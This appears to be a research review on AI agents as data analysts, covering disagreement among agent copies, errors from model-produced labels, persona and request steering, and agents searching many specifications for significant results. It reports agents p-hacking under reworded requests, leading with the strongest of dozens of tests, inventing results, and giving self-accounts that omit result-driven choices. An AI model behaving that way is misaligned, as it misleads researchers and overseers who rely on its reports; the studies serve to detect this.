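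In the last round, every agent saw the five reports that the AI reviewers had rated highest. Compared with the first round, the spread of the agents' results fell by 98% for the quoted spread, 80% for price impact and 43% for the realised spread. It did not change for volume, and it grew for efficiency and volatility. Gao and Xiao emphasise reductions of 80% to 99%, but for some trends these apply only among agents using the same measure.

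The agents' changes in how they measured volume suggest that they were copying. Two of the five reports measured volume in shares, two in dollars and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, and of the 60 that had used shares, 41 switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. If the agents had been judging which measure was better, most of the switches should have gone the same way.

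Copying also changed the answer on volatility. Almost no agent treated 2020 and 2022 as special years in the first round, but 96% did after seeing the top five reports. The typical estimate dropped from 3.1% a year to 0.2% or 1.2%, depending on whether the agent took logarithms. Setting those years apart makes sense if the question is about ordinary years, but not if it is about the whole decade. The agents' near-unanimity does not show which question was meant, and it may partly reflect the preferences of the AI reviewers who picked the reports.

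### The same prompt, ten times over

The SPY agents could choose their own measures and statistical models. Cui and Alexander (2026) left far fewer choices open in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*. They gave six language models from three companies a five-step task using data on 3,718 public appointments in New Brunswick. The last step was to regress the reappointment rate on the number of appointments. They ran each combination of model, prompt style and temperature ten times, for 480 attempts in total.

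The prompt specified the regression, so the differences had to come from how the scripts prepared the data. Some scripts left out files or read the years differently. Some sorted tied records in another order, which changed who counted as a first appointment, and some dropped records with no department. The slopes fell into clusters and differed in sign as well as size, and results could differ even at temperature zero. Most runs still found no significant relationship, as the human analysis had, but a few would have led a reader to the opposite conclusion.

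Data preparation was also a major source of disagreement among economists in the DACA experiment. But Cui and Alexander's models wrote their code in one go and could not inspect the output, so errors such as leaving out a year's file probably account for more of the variation than they would with a full agent.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* that an AI agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how much its conclusions varied. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex answer eleven yes-or-no questions 100 times each, on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For a data set on Californian schools, the scores averaged 56 with a standard deviation of 20, so about four runs in ten would have leaned towards no if the scores were roughly bell-shaped. Some of that variation may come from the prompts, which differed slightly and sometimes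 included a leading statement. The agent was steadier on other questions. It consistently said yes for the red-card data, and on average it leaned towards no for the hurricane names, much as human reanalysts have done.

### When a language model labels the data

Some data sets begin as text. To test whether one party's speeches are more hostile than another's, researchers must first label each speech, and they increasingly use language models to do this. Choosing the model and the prompt is then their first analytic decision.

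In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, had 18 models produce 13 million labels, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They compared each conclusion with the one the reference labels supported. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. Missed effects were more common than false positives.

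Part of that 31% comes from the significance threshold, since the error rate approached 70% when the p-value was near 0.05. But the problem isn't limited to borderline cases, because the labels often distorted the size of an effect even when they led to the right conclusion. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models. Prompt wording explained very little of this variation.

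A highly accurate model can still produce a false result. Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments from tutored pupils and 1,000 from other pupils as positive or negative, and exactly half of each group's comments are truly positive. The model makes no mistakes on the other pupils' comments but labels 100 negative comments from tutored pupils as positive. It is 95% accurate overall, but it labels 60% of the tutored pupils' comments as positive and 50% of the other pupils', a difference with a p-value below 0.0001. Labelling more comments would make the false result look more certain. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the same point about a model with 95% accuracy, and *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes the choice of model as a choice of "error profile".

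Newer models probably label better than those Baumann and colleagues tested, but better labelling removes the bias only if the remaining errors are unrelated to what the researcher is comparing. Checking against human labels helps. With just 100 human labels and no model labels, Baumann and colleagues got false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. Corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but could make missed effects far more common.

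The choice of model and prompt is also easy to exploit. For 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one of the tested combinations gave a significant result.

### Do agents cover the human range?

The most direct comparison comes from Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 158 times on the six questions about EuroStoxx futures that the 164 human teams had answered, with the same instructions and the same data. The agents' choices were much more uniform:

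| Choice | AI agents | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a linear trend over time | 100% | 35% to 36% |
| Average the percentage changes | 0% | 58% to 60% |
| Remove or cap outliers | 0% | 32% to 34% |
| Drop the start and end of the trading day | 0% | 16% to 24% |
| Use daily figures | 1% to 3% | 32% to 37% |
| Measure volume in euros, not contracts | 51% | 30% |

*Choices for market efficiency and clients' share of volume. The last row applies only to clients' share.*

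Some of this uniformity may come from the set-up. The data were confidential, so the model wrote its code from a description of the file and never saw the prices. An analyst who has not seen any outliers has less reason to remove them, and about 15% of the SPY agents, who could explore their data, did trim or cap extreme values. Not seeing the data is a weaker explanation for the linear trend, because all 150 SPY agents fitted one too. Gao and Xiao suspect that their instructions encouraged it, but Huang and colleagues used the same instructions as the human teams, most of which did not fit a linear trend.

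The narrower range was partly an advantage here, because the agents avoided averaging daily percentage changes, the method that produced absurd trends of thousands of per cent a year in the human study. In *AI "Errors"*, a short post about the paper, Menkveld (2026) calls this a benevolent type of AI error, using "error" to mean only a departure from what the human teams did.

The agents used fewer kinds of analysis than the human teams, but their results were not always closer together. The middle half of the agents' estimates covered a narrower range than the human teams' for three trends, an equally wide range for one and a wider range for two. The clearest exception was the share of clients' orders that were market orders, where a tenth of the agents reported growth of at least 120% a year. A share cannot grow that fast for 17 years. Huang and colleagues recalculated the trend using the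 choices they had identified in each agent's code, and every estimate lay between −1.1% and −0.1%. The extreme figures were therefore probably caused by mistakes in the code or the units.

Agents disagreed more than people did on those two trends, which complicates Gao and Xiao's suggestion that disagreement among agents is a plausible lower limit on the disagreement to expect from people. Their practical advice to run agents before a study begins still makes sense, because running a few dozen is a cheap way to find ambiguous terms such as "trading volume", which has two meanings.

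*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compares the forks in analyses of the red-card data. It used language models to extract every decision from the code of 204 agent analyses and 19 human ones, without a prepared list of categories. The agent analyses came from *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), which also varied the agents' personas. The combined map has 317 forks with 777 options, but most forks appear in only a few analyses. Seventeen forks were both common and contested. The choice of standard error was the strongest predictor of whether an analysis supported the hypothesis, as one would expect when the estimate is close to the significance threshold.

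Adding the 19 human scripts changed the map only modestly, which Balaji and colleagues see as a sign that agents and people face largely the same decisions. But so few scripts could hardly have changed much in a map built mostly from 204 others. The team leaves open whether the two groups cover the same range. Reading the reports would not answer that either, because 7% to 9% of the decisions appeared only in the code.

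The evidence so far suggests that AI agents without an assigned view recognise many of the decisions on which human analysts differ, but use fewer of the options. Varying the prompts can widen the range. When Miao and colleagues gave agents personas, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views on immigration.

### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

When agents make the same choices and get nearly the same number, a random slip in the code becomes an unlikely explanation. Their agreement says much less about whether the choices were good, because copies of one model share its habits. If the errors of every pair of analysts have correlation *r*, the average of *n* analysts is only as precise as the average of

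*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 copies are worth about two independent analysts, and adding more copies can never take the figure above two. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI analysts, and it will differ from one question to another.

Gao and Xiao offer a more favourable interpretation: the agents learned from the research literature which methods are in dispute, and their choices reflect that dispute. This may explain which methods the agents choose, but not how often they choose each one. Sonnet and Opus presumably learned from much the same literature, yet 87% of one model's agents chose autocorrelation and none of the other's did. The method a model chooses most often is therefore a poor guide to what researchers in the field would choose.

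In a later check, Gao and Xiao gave the SPY task to 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models. Thirty-four counted shares rather than dollars, and the middle half of the volume estimates spanned 1.7 points, down from 10.7. Someone who ran only those agents would have seen near-unanimous evidence that trading had declined, while someone who ran only Opus, which chose dollars 80% of the time, would have concluded that it had grown. Using models from both companies would have revealed the choice between shares and dollars, but not the choice of a linear trend, which all 308 Claude and GPT-5.2 agents made and only about a third of the human teams did.

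## Steering an AI analyst with beliefs and requests

Nobody told the agents in the previous section which conclusion to favor, but users often do, either by saying they believe the hypothesis or by asking for analyses that support it. Language models are prone to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with what the user seems to think, so either kind of hint might change what an AI analyst reports. Experiments published in 2026 found that requests for support clearly can change it. Their results differ on whether a stated belief is enough, and the effect seems to depend on how much searching the agent does and how recent the model is.

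### Five personas, from sceptic to advocate

For *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu wrote five *personas*, which are beliefs or attitudes assigned to an agent in its instructions. In the neutral persona, they asked only for a rigorous analysis. In the sceptical one, they added that the hypothesis was probably false, and in the positive one, that it was surely true and that the result would complete a manuscript. In the fourth, they asked the agent to look for the specifications that best supported the hypothesis while keeping to conventional practice. In the fifth, they pushed much harder for the same thing.

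The agents tested three hypotheses. The first was the red-card question. The second, from a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, was that AI assistance makes programmers slower. The third, from American election surveys, was that people who watch more television news have policy positions that match their ideology more closely. Each task came with a fixed estimand, such as the adjusted difference in the chance of a red card, so disagreements should not have come from agents answering different questions. Bertran and colleagues carried out 4,946 runs using four models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

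The AI analyst declared the hypothesis supported in a larger share of runs under the strongest request than under the sceptical persona. The difference was 34 percentage points for television news and 66 points for the programming trial, and its direction was the same for all four models. Most of the increase came from the two personas that asked for support. Results under the sceptical and positive personas, which held opposite beliefs but asked for nothing, differed only modestly. Bertran and colleagues compare this with the human red-card study, where analysts' initial beliefs also had little connection with their results.

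The gap in verdicts was largest in the randomised trial, at 66 points, even though random assignment removes many of the reasons for choosing one set of covariates over another. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the gaps differ because the underlying effects differ in strength. Verdicts flip easily near the significance threshold, as they did among the human teams, so the estimates themselves may not have moved furthest in that trial.

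### What an auditor with the full log caught

A separate AI auditor read the complete transcript of every run, including the commands and their output. Pilot runs had shown why this was necessary. Some agents had written confident reports of invented results, and others had recited the published red-card findings from memory instead of analyzing the file. The auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%), and it rejected far more of those in which the agent had been asked for support:

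| Persona | Runs rejected, all four models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Neutral | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| Positive | 22% | 3% | 31% |
| Asked for support | 53% | 41% | 82% |
| Asked for support, strongly | 57% | 48% | 84% |

The auditor's comments show that agents that were asked for supporting evidence searched through specifications and overstated their findings much more often than other agents did. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the personas but did not close it.

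The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models tested. That model had the lowest rejection rate overall (18%), which may be because its work was better or because the auditor was the same model.

An audit also offers limited protection when a user can easily rerun the analysis. If 43% of the strongly steered runs pass, a user needs 2.3 attempts on average to get one through. With Qwen3 Coder, whose runs passed 16% of the time, it takes about six. Getting a run that both passes and supports the hypothesis takes somewhat more attempts. Readers could learn much more from the audit if the user also had to disclose the rejected runs.

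### Open requests, reworded requests and verdicts

Samuel Asher and five co-authors tested requests more directly in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (2026), running 640 sessions on data from four political-science papers. The agents refused when openly asked to p-hack, but they complied with some reworded requests and produced inflated estimates. Miao and colleagues cite both this study and the five-persona experiment as evidence that explicit prompting can inflate estimates, while a hint about the desired direction changes them only modestly.

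Refusals are an unreliable safeguard because an honest robustness check and a search for a desired result can involve the same commands. In both cases, the agent runs many specifications and compares them. They differ in what the agent reports afterwards, and an agent that judges a request by its wording can easily mistake one for the other.

A request can also change the verdict without changing the analysis. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a guide for users of OpenAI's Codex, summarises an experiment in which confirmatory wording raised the share of "supported" verdicts from 10% to 90%. The agents ran the same statistics but left out one of the rules for deciding what counted as support.

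The guide also describes a test in which Codex judged whether published findings could be reproduced. A confirmatory prompt raised its accuracy on reproducible findings from 62% to 74% but lowered its accuracy on the others from 90% to 60%. The prompt made Codex more likely to judge a finding reproducible, whether or not it was. If half the findings are reproducible and Codex answers only yes or no, the chance that a yes is correct falls from 86% to 65%.

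### A hundred models for each belief

Miao and colleagues argue that belief alone can be enough. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree:

| Question | Data | Opposing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for welfare? | the international surveys used in the 73-team study | for and against immigration |
| Does coffee affect health? | an American health survey, 2013 to 2023 | for and against coffee |
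| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | about 51,000 American high-school students | believer and sceptic |
| Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | 5,912 people in a microbiome project | believer and sceptic |

Each persona was a short paragraph based on a position from the literature. Twenty agents received each one, for a total of 160 reports. The agents ran in Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6. Every agent was told to analyze the data rigorously, and none was told to p-hack or reach a particular result.

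The agent worked in ten rounds. In each round it fitted ten specifications, varying the outcome, exposure, sample, covariates and type of model. It used the results of all earlier rounds to plan the next. After the tenth round, it shortlisted ten of the 100 results and then chose one of those as its main finding.

The researchers' "belief-only priming" did more than state a belief. The immigration personas included instructions to approach the analysis from the agent's own perspective and to trust its judgement about which findings were most credible. Each round began with a reminder to recall that perspective. The task also required the agent to search widely and keep a single result, so the experiment measures how a belief affects a search the agent was told to do. Without that instruction, the agent might search much less.

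On the immigration question, the average estimate reported by the pro-immigration agents was 0.020 higher than that reported by the anti-immigration agents, a difference of two points in the change in public support for each extra percentage point of immigrants. The typical specification the agents tried gave an estimate of only −0.0017, so this gap was about twelve times the size of the typical estimate.

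The gap was 72% of the 0.028 gap that Miao and colleagues calculated for human teams. That percentage is rough, partly because it depends on how the human teams are grouped. Miao and colleagues classed teams as anti-immigration if they strongly believed the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for welfare. Borjas and Breznau grouped teams by their views on immigration law. The raw gap under that grouping is 0.033, which would lower the percentage to about 60%. The personas combined both kinds of belief, so they do not exactly match either grouping.

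Opposing personas also produced different results on the other three questions. The sceptics reported smaller effects of social media and gut bacteria than the believers did, which shows that an analyst who wants to find no effect can selectively report the weakest estimate, just as an advocate can report the strongest.

Three further tests on the immigration question help explain the gap:

- **Null data.** Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The personas still differed, by 0.008. No true effect could have produced that gap, so it came from the agents' choices. It was 40% of the gap in the real data, perhaps because the real data contained more patterns to choose between.
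- **A fixed estimand.** They told every agent to estimate the effect of immigrants' share of the population on a combined welfare score. A similar gap remained, so the agents had not simply answered different questions.
- **Another model.** Codex, running GPT-5.4, also produced a similar gap.

The two sides differed even more in statistical significance. Miao and colleagues report a gap of 5.7 between the two personas' average *z*-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors), compared with 0.6 among the human teams. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) puts the gap at 4.2, based on Miao and colleagues' supplementary figure, but even that is seven times the human gap. The personas' gap was smaller than the human teams' in the estimates but much larger in *z*, which suggests that the agents' standard errors were smaller. A reader would have seen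 two sets of contradictory results, both reported with great confidence. Each report took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

### Exploration and selection

Unlike the organisers of the human studies, Miao and colleagues had a log of all 100 models behind each report, so they could see when the two sides diverged.

In the first round, there was almost no difference between opposing personas on any of the four questions. The gap widened over the ten rounds as the agents decided what to try next, and widened again when each agent chose its main finding. Miao and colleagues call the first process *exploration* and measure it by how much the gap grows between round 1 and round 10. They call the second *selection* and measure it by how much further the gap grows between the average model of round 10 and the final report. Suppose the immigration gap was 0.001 in round 1 and 0.010 in round 10 (both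 figures are invented). Exploration would then account for 0.009 of the final gap of 0.020, and selection for 0.010. Both processes contributed substantially on all four questions.

The two stages are less separate than this calculation suggests. An agent that plans round 6 after seeing the results of rounds 1 to 5 is already selecting, because it can pursue the choices that gave welcome results. The agent could also base its final report on any round, not just the tenth.

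Selection alone can create a large gap between two agents' reports. Suppose both agents run the same 100 analyses of an effect that is really zero, and one reports the highest estimate while the other reports the lowest. If the analyses have a correlation of 0.8, the formula from the section on choosing an analysis after seeing the data gives reported estimates that are on average about 1.1 standard errors from zero, in opposite directions, and so about 2.2 standard errors apart.

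In practice the agents did not run the same analyses. Miao and colleagues pooled the models from all rounds, added those of 20 agents with a neutral persona, and kept the 4,392 that passed review, 71% of which gave a negative estimate. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Models using the stock of immigrants tended to give negative results, while those using the flow tended to give positive ones. The odds that a pro-immigration agent used a flow measure were 2.2 times those for an anti-immigration agent. The same choice helped to separate the human teams in Borjas and Breznau's analysis. Overall, the more an analytic option favoured positive results, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to use it (a rank correlation of 0.72).

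The agents' notes suggest how this happens. Two agents with opposite personas fitted nearly the same simple regression to data pooled across all the countries and got nearly the same negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent wrote that such models "show consistently negative AME (immigration → less welfare support)", where AME is the average marginal effect. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to compare each country with itself over time instead.

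The pro-immigration agent's objection is a good one, because countries differ in many ways besides immigration, and a careful reviewer might well have raised it too. But only the agent with an unwelcome result did. The method this agent picked did not reliably favour its side either. Across the 4,392 models, comparing countries with themselves made a positive result slightly less likely. A belief can therefore bias an analysis even when the analyst doesn't know which method will help. The analyst only has to accept welcome results and keep questioning unwelcome ones.

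The pattern over the rounds also helps reconcile this experiment with the five-persona one. Bertran and colleagues found that belief had little effect when each agent carried out one analysis in its own way. Miao and colleagues found that belief had almost no effect in round 1, and mattered only once the agents had results to react to and a choice to make. The experiments also differed in their questions, models and outcome measures, so this explanation remains untested. If it is right, a user's opinion is most dangerous in a long session with many rounds of revision.

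### What the reviewers could judge

A second AI agent first checked each final analysis and corrected its standard errors where necessary. An AI reviewer running GPT-5.4 then judged whether each analysis had a major methodological error, and passed 137 of the 160 (86%). The pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas, so the review gave no sign that one side had used worse methods.

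People with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field also judged 40 of the analyses, three people to each. At least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). Both they and the AI reviewer saw a summary of one specification, much as a journal's readers would, and not the other 99 models. Their instructions were to pass anything that a competent researcher could defend as one reasonable approach.

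The 78% figure is weaker evidence of the analyses' quality than it appears. Individual reviewers passed 69% of analyses on average, and if each had passed analyses at random at that rate, a majority of three would have passed 77%. The published agreement score implies that two human reviewers gave the same verdict on about 60% of analyses, compared with 57% for random verdicts. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 70%, a little better than the 62% or 63% expected if each had passed three quarters of the analyses at random.

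The experts therefore hardly agreed on which analyses were flawed. This weakens the claim that the opposing conclusions came from sound analyses, because nobody can say with confidence which ones were sound. But it strengthens the warning about review. If three trained readers cannot agree on whether one specification has a major error, they are very unlikely to be able to tell from its summary that an agent picked it out of 100. The auditor in the five-persona experiment could see the agent's search because it read the whole transcript.

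### The same personas on newer models

In November 2026 Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the same persona prompts. They used the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two newer ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna:

| | Original, Sonnet 4.6 | Repeat, Sonnet 4.6 | Repeat, Sonnet 5.5 | Repeat, GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-immigration reports with a significant negative effect | 12 of 17 | 13 of 18 | 0 of 20 | none |
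| Pro-immigration reports with a significant positive effect | 9 of 17 | 9 of 19 | 0 of 20 | none |
| Average *z*, anti minus pro | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| 95% interval | −5.5 to −2.9 | −5.3 to −3.7 | +0.1 to +0.8 | 0.0 to +0.5 |

*Only reports that passed methodological review. A negative difference in z means that the results leaned the way the personas did.*

The effect reappeared almost exactly with Sonnet 4.6 and vanished with the newer models. The little that remained leaned slightly against the personas.

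Gunsilius and colleagues also found errors in the data file that Miao and colleagues had released. The file listed some respondents under the wrong country, and some of its outcome columns contained the wrong survey questions. The main repetition used a corrected file. Sonnet 4.6 gave similar results on both files, with a *z* gap of −3.8 on the faulty one, so the errors did not create the original finding.

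The repetition overturns the general claim that giving a frontier agent a belief is enough to make its conclusions follow it. It supports the narrower claim that this happened with Sonnet 4.6, a result a second team has now reproduced. Gunsilius and colleagues connect the change with a 2026 paper by Queen and Zou, which found that most findings about language models disappear or shrink within 15 months of publication. (Zou also co-wrote the persona study.) The results of the five-persona experiment may not hold for newer models either, since it used even older ones.

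The reason for the change is unclear. The newer models may be less easily swayed, but the repetition also replaced the agent that repaired the standard errors, because it always ran on the same model as the analyst. A stricter repairer would make fewer results significant, whatever the analyst believed. But larger standard errors would shrink a gap in *z* without reversing it, and for Sonnet 5.5 the gap did reverse, which makes it more likely that the analysts themselves had changed. Comparing the estimates as well as the *z*-statistics would help to settle this.

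Several of the original findings are unaffected. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated only the immigration question, so their results don't show whether newer AI models would still follow a persona on coffee, social media or gut bacteria. The 4,392 models that passed review still include many positive and many negative results. Someone who wants one or the other can run neutral agents and pick a result themselves, without needing a biased agent. They can also keep using an older AI model.

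An agent that resists a persona can still report results selectively. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the immigration data with a request written as if by a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted to lead a policy brief with the most compelling finding. The agent tried all six survey questions on welfare and found a negative estimate for each, the opposite of what such a think tank would want. It then led with the question on government responsibility for the unemployed because that gave "the clearest negative estimate". Support was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale in a country with 10 percentage points more immigrants (p = 0.012).

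The agent led with this analysis in 13 of 20 repeat runs, and in 11 of 20 when the request came from a group that wanted less immigration. The client's politics made no clear difference, but the agent had still compared six results and reported the one that looked strongest.

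## AI analysts that search for a compelling result

GPT-6-Luna led the think tank's brief with its strongest-looking result. Nobody could say whether that result was false, because the true link between immigration and support for welfare is unknown. Gunsilius and colleagues measured how often such a search ends in a false finding by giving agents data in which every effect was zero.

### A trial in which nothing works

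They simulated 100 randomised trials of an invented employment-support programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, and a random half of the participants at each site entered the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as employment, debt and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The simulation gave the programme no effect on any outcome, so any difference between the groups came from chance.

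The agent received the data, a codebook and a request for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. The codebook fixed the type of regression and standard error, but the agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the covariates and which participants to include. The agent was asked to explain its choice and discuss the finding's exploratory nature, but the request did not mention significance.

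| Model | Led with a significant result | Tests run, by the agent's own count (median) | Gave no concrete reason for doubt at the start | Said at the start that the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 90 | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 312 | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 342 | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 378 | 35% | 54% |

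*The last three columns cover only the reports that led with a significant result.*

A single test fixed in advance would have been significant in 5% of the trials. Testing every outcome at both dates takes 18 tests, which would produce one or more false positives in at most 60% of trials. GPT-6-Luna's rate of 98% is what 76 independent tests would produce, so it must also have searched through subgroups and covariates.

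The models differed less in how hard they searched than in what they did with the results. Opus counted the most tests and led with a significant result least often. Among more than 300 tests, a few are almost bound to be significant by chance, so when Opus led with a non-significant result it had probably passed over several significant ones. (The counts come only from reports with a significant lead, so Opus may have searched less in the others.)

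The percentages also overstate how many readers would be misled, because some agents cast doubt on their own main result. Another model read the first 800 characters of each report with the statistics hidden. In 65% of Sonnet's significant reports, the agent said right away that the finding failed, for example because it was consistent with chance. If we count only reports that led with a significant result and gave no concrete reason at the start to doubt it, the shares are about 83% for Luna, 62% for Sol, 23% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus.

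Further down in their reports, Sol, Sonnet and Opus nearly always corrected their p-value for the number of tests, and Luna did so 58% of the time. But the corrected figure appeared in the opening of only 7% to 25% of the reports of a significant result, depending on the model, and no agent submitted it as the p-value of its finding. Someone who reads only the first paragraph will therefore usually miss the corrected figure, and a program that collects the submitted p-values will never pick it up.

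### Real studies with a placebo treatment

AI analysts might behave unusually on simulated data, so Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from three studies in a leading economics journal. The first tested a workplace wellness programme, and the second tested a video for employed mothers about the long-run financial effects of employment choices such as working hours. In both, they shuffled the record of who had received the treatment. The third was a survey on ethical shopping, to which they added a column for a treatment that nobody had received. They left the rest of the data unchanged.

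GPT-6-Luna analyzed 34 versions of each of the three studies and reported a significant effect of the placebo in 34, 33 and 32 of them, or 97% overall. These results are unlikely to come from memory of the published findings, because Gunsilius and colleagues had removed names and relabelled the variables, and they found no mention of the original papers in the logs of 24,542 sessions.

The analyses themselves were valid tests. Suppose an agent reports that the employment programme reduced food insecurity among parents after 12 months. The agent chose that analysis because, in this trial, more food-insecure parents were in the comparison group by chance. In a new trial, chance is no more likely to favour that analysis than any other, so the same code gives a false positive the usual 5% of the time.

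Gunsilius and colleagues could check this because every agent had saved a program that reran only its chosen analysis. They ran the programs that Luna had written in a second set of simulated trials, where it was given the same request, on thousands of new data sets that contained no effect. Between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant. The problem therefore comes from pairing an analysis with the data that suggested it, so nobody can find it by reading the code.

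In that second set of trials, the programme did affect some outcomes, including employment after 12 months, which it raised by 6.2 percentage points. Luna reported a significant headline result in all 99 usable trials, compared with 98% of trials in which the programme had no effect. By the calculation in the section on choosing an analysis after seeing the data, a reader who thought the programme was 50% likely to have an effect should raise that to only 50.5% after seeing a significant headline. The reader can still learn something from which outcome Luna chose and how small the p-value is. Even so, 12 of the 99 headlines were about outcomes that the programme had not changed.

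### Choosing the option that gives the smaller p-value

The null trials show how often a search ends in a significant result, but not which analytic choices lead to one. To study those choices, Gunsilius and colleagues used data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. The usual analysis subtracts Pennsylvania's change in employment from New Jersey's.

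The agent was asked to explore several defensible analyses and lead with "the most statistically compelling finding" among those it could justify, a more pointed request than the one in the null trials. GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had *raised* employment by 2.97 workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). Card and Krueger had reported 2.30 (p = 0.055) from a very similar regression, but they had counted managers, used a different standard error and kept only restaurants with complete wage data. These few small, defensible differences were enough to make the result statistically significant.

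One run cannot show whether the p-value influenced those choices, so Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agent another 3,000 times, each time on 150 restaurants drawn at random. Because the samples differ by chance, the option that gives the smallest p-value changes from draw to draw. For each run, they took the agent's final regression, replaced one choice with each of the alternatives, and recorded which option would have given the smallest p-value.

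The two decisions that most affected significance were how to count employment (full-time equivalents with or without managers, full-time workers only, or total headcount) and whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. For both decisions, the agents chose every option at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it did not. For one option the ratio was 12.6, which means the agents chose it at most 8% of the time when it did not give the most significant result.

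Significance was only one influence on the agents' choices. When another measure of employment would have given a smaller p-value, they still counted full-time equivalents without managers 39% of the time, so this seems to have been their default. Some of the link between choice and significance may also have a legitimate explanation. Adjusting for the chain is most useful when chains differ a lot, which is also when it shrinks the standard error most. It is harder to think of a similar reason for switching between measures of employment. The reported p-values bunched just below 0.05, which Gunsilius and colleagues attribute mostly to the search over specifications.

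A reviewer would find almost nothing to object to in these runs. GPT-6.1-Sol read each run's stated model and final code, with the estimates, p-values and comments removed, and found no major methodological error in 98.5% of runs. The figure rose to 99.5% after Claude Opus 5.5 audited the verdicts. Hiding the results is the right way to judge a method on its merits, but it also hides any sign that the result determined the choice of method. In the persona experiment, an AI reviewer had passed 86% of the analyses. As agents make fewer mistakes, fewer selected results will contain an error that a review of methods could catch.

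Given the same request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead declined to lead with the most significant finding in 97% of its runs. On the full data, it had evidently taken about 30 looks, and it explained that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Its behaviour was consistent with that explanation, since it chose its original analysis again in 90% of the draws whether or not that analysis gave a p-value at least as small as the original. Luna chose its original analysis again in 13% of the draws where the p-value was at least as small, and in 7% of the others.

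Sonnet mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of its sessions, so it might have been following their published paper. But after Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data, Sonnet was still no more likely to choose an analysis when its p-value was favourable.

The same model led with a significant result in 74% of the null trials, so its restraint depends on the task. There are two possible explanations, though nobody has tested either. The wording may matter, because a request for the "most statistically compelling" result is easier to recognise as an invitation to p-hack than a request for a "compelling, defensible" one. Agents in earlier experiments likewise refused explicit requests to p-hack but accepted reworded ones. It may also matter that the minimum-wage study has a standard analysis to fall back on, whereas an agent in the null trials had to pick one of nine outcomes.

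### Agents' accounts of their own search

Sonnet described its behaviour in the minimum-wage task accurately, but GPT-6-Luna's notes on the think tank's request are less reliable. After its first regression, Luna wrote that trying the other survey questions was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". But it then led with the question on unemployment because that gave the clearest estimate.

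Gunsilius and colleagues reran Luna 1,000 times on random sets of 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the unemployment analysis in 79 of the 500 sets where that analysis gave a p-value at least as small as the one reported, and in 32 of the 500 where it did not. This corresponds to a *selection multiplier* of 2.42, which means that Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose the analysis when its p-value was that favourable as it was overall. (The next section explains how to use this number to correct the p-value.)

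Luna's note may have been true in a narrow sense. Luna kept the same regression and changed only the survey question, so the results affected its choice of question but not its choice of regression. An agent can describe most of its choices correctly and still leave out the one its results influenced.

Even if an agent counts its own tests honestly, the count covers only the tests that one set of data prompted. The error rate also depends on what the agent would have tried if the data had looked different, as it does for human analysts on forking paths. In the minimum-wage task, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications in its original run. Its count ranged from 6 to 194 on the smaller draws, and from 12 to 1,252 in 200 runs with the state labels shuffled.

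### How a true report can mislead

When defensible analyses disagree, an AI can favour a conclusion without making a false statement if it has a preference among the results, if trying many analyses takes little effort, and if the reader sees only the chosen result.

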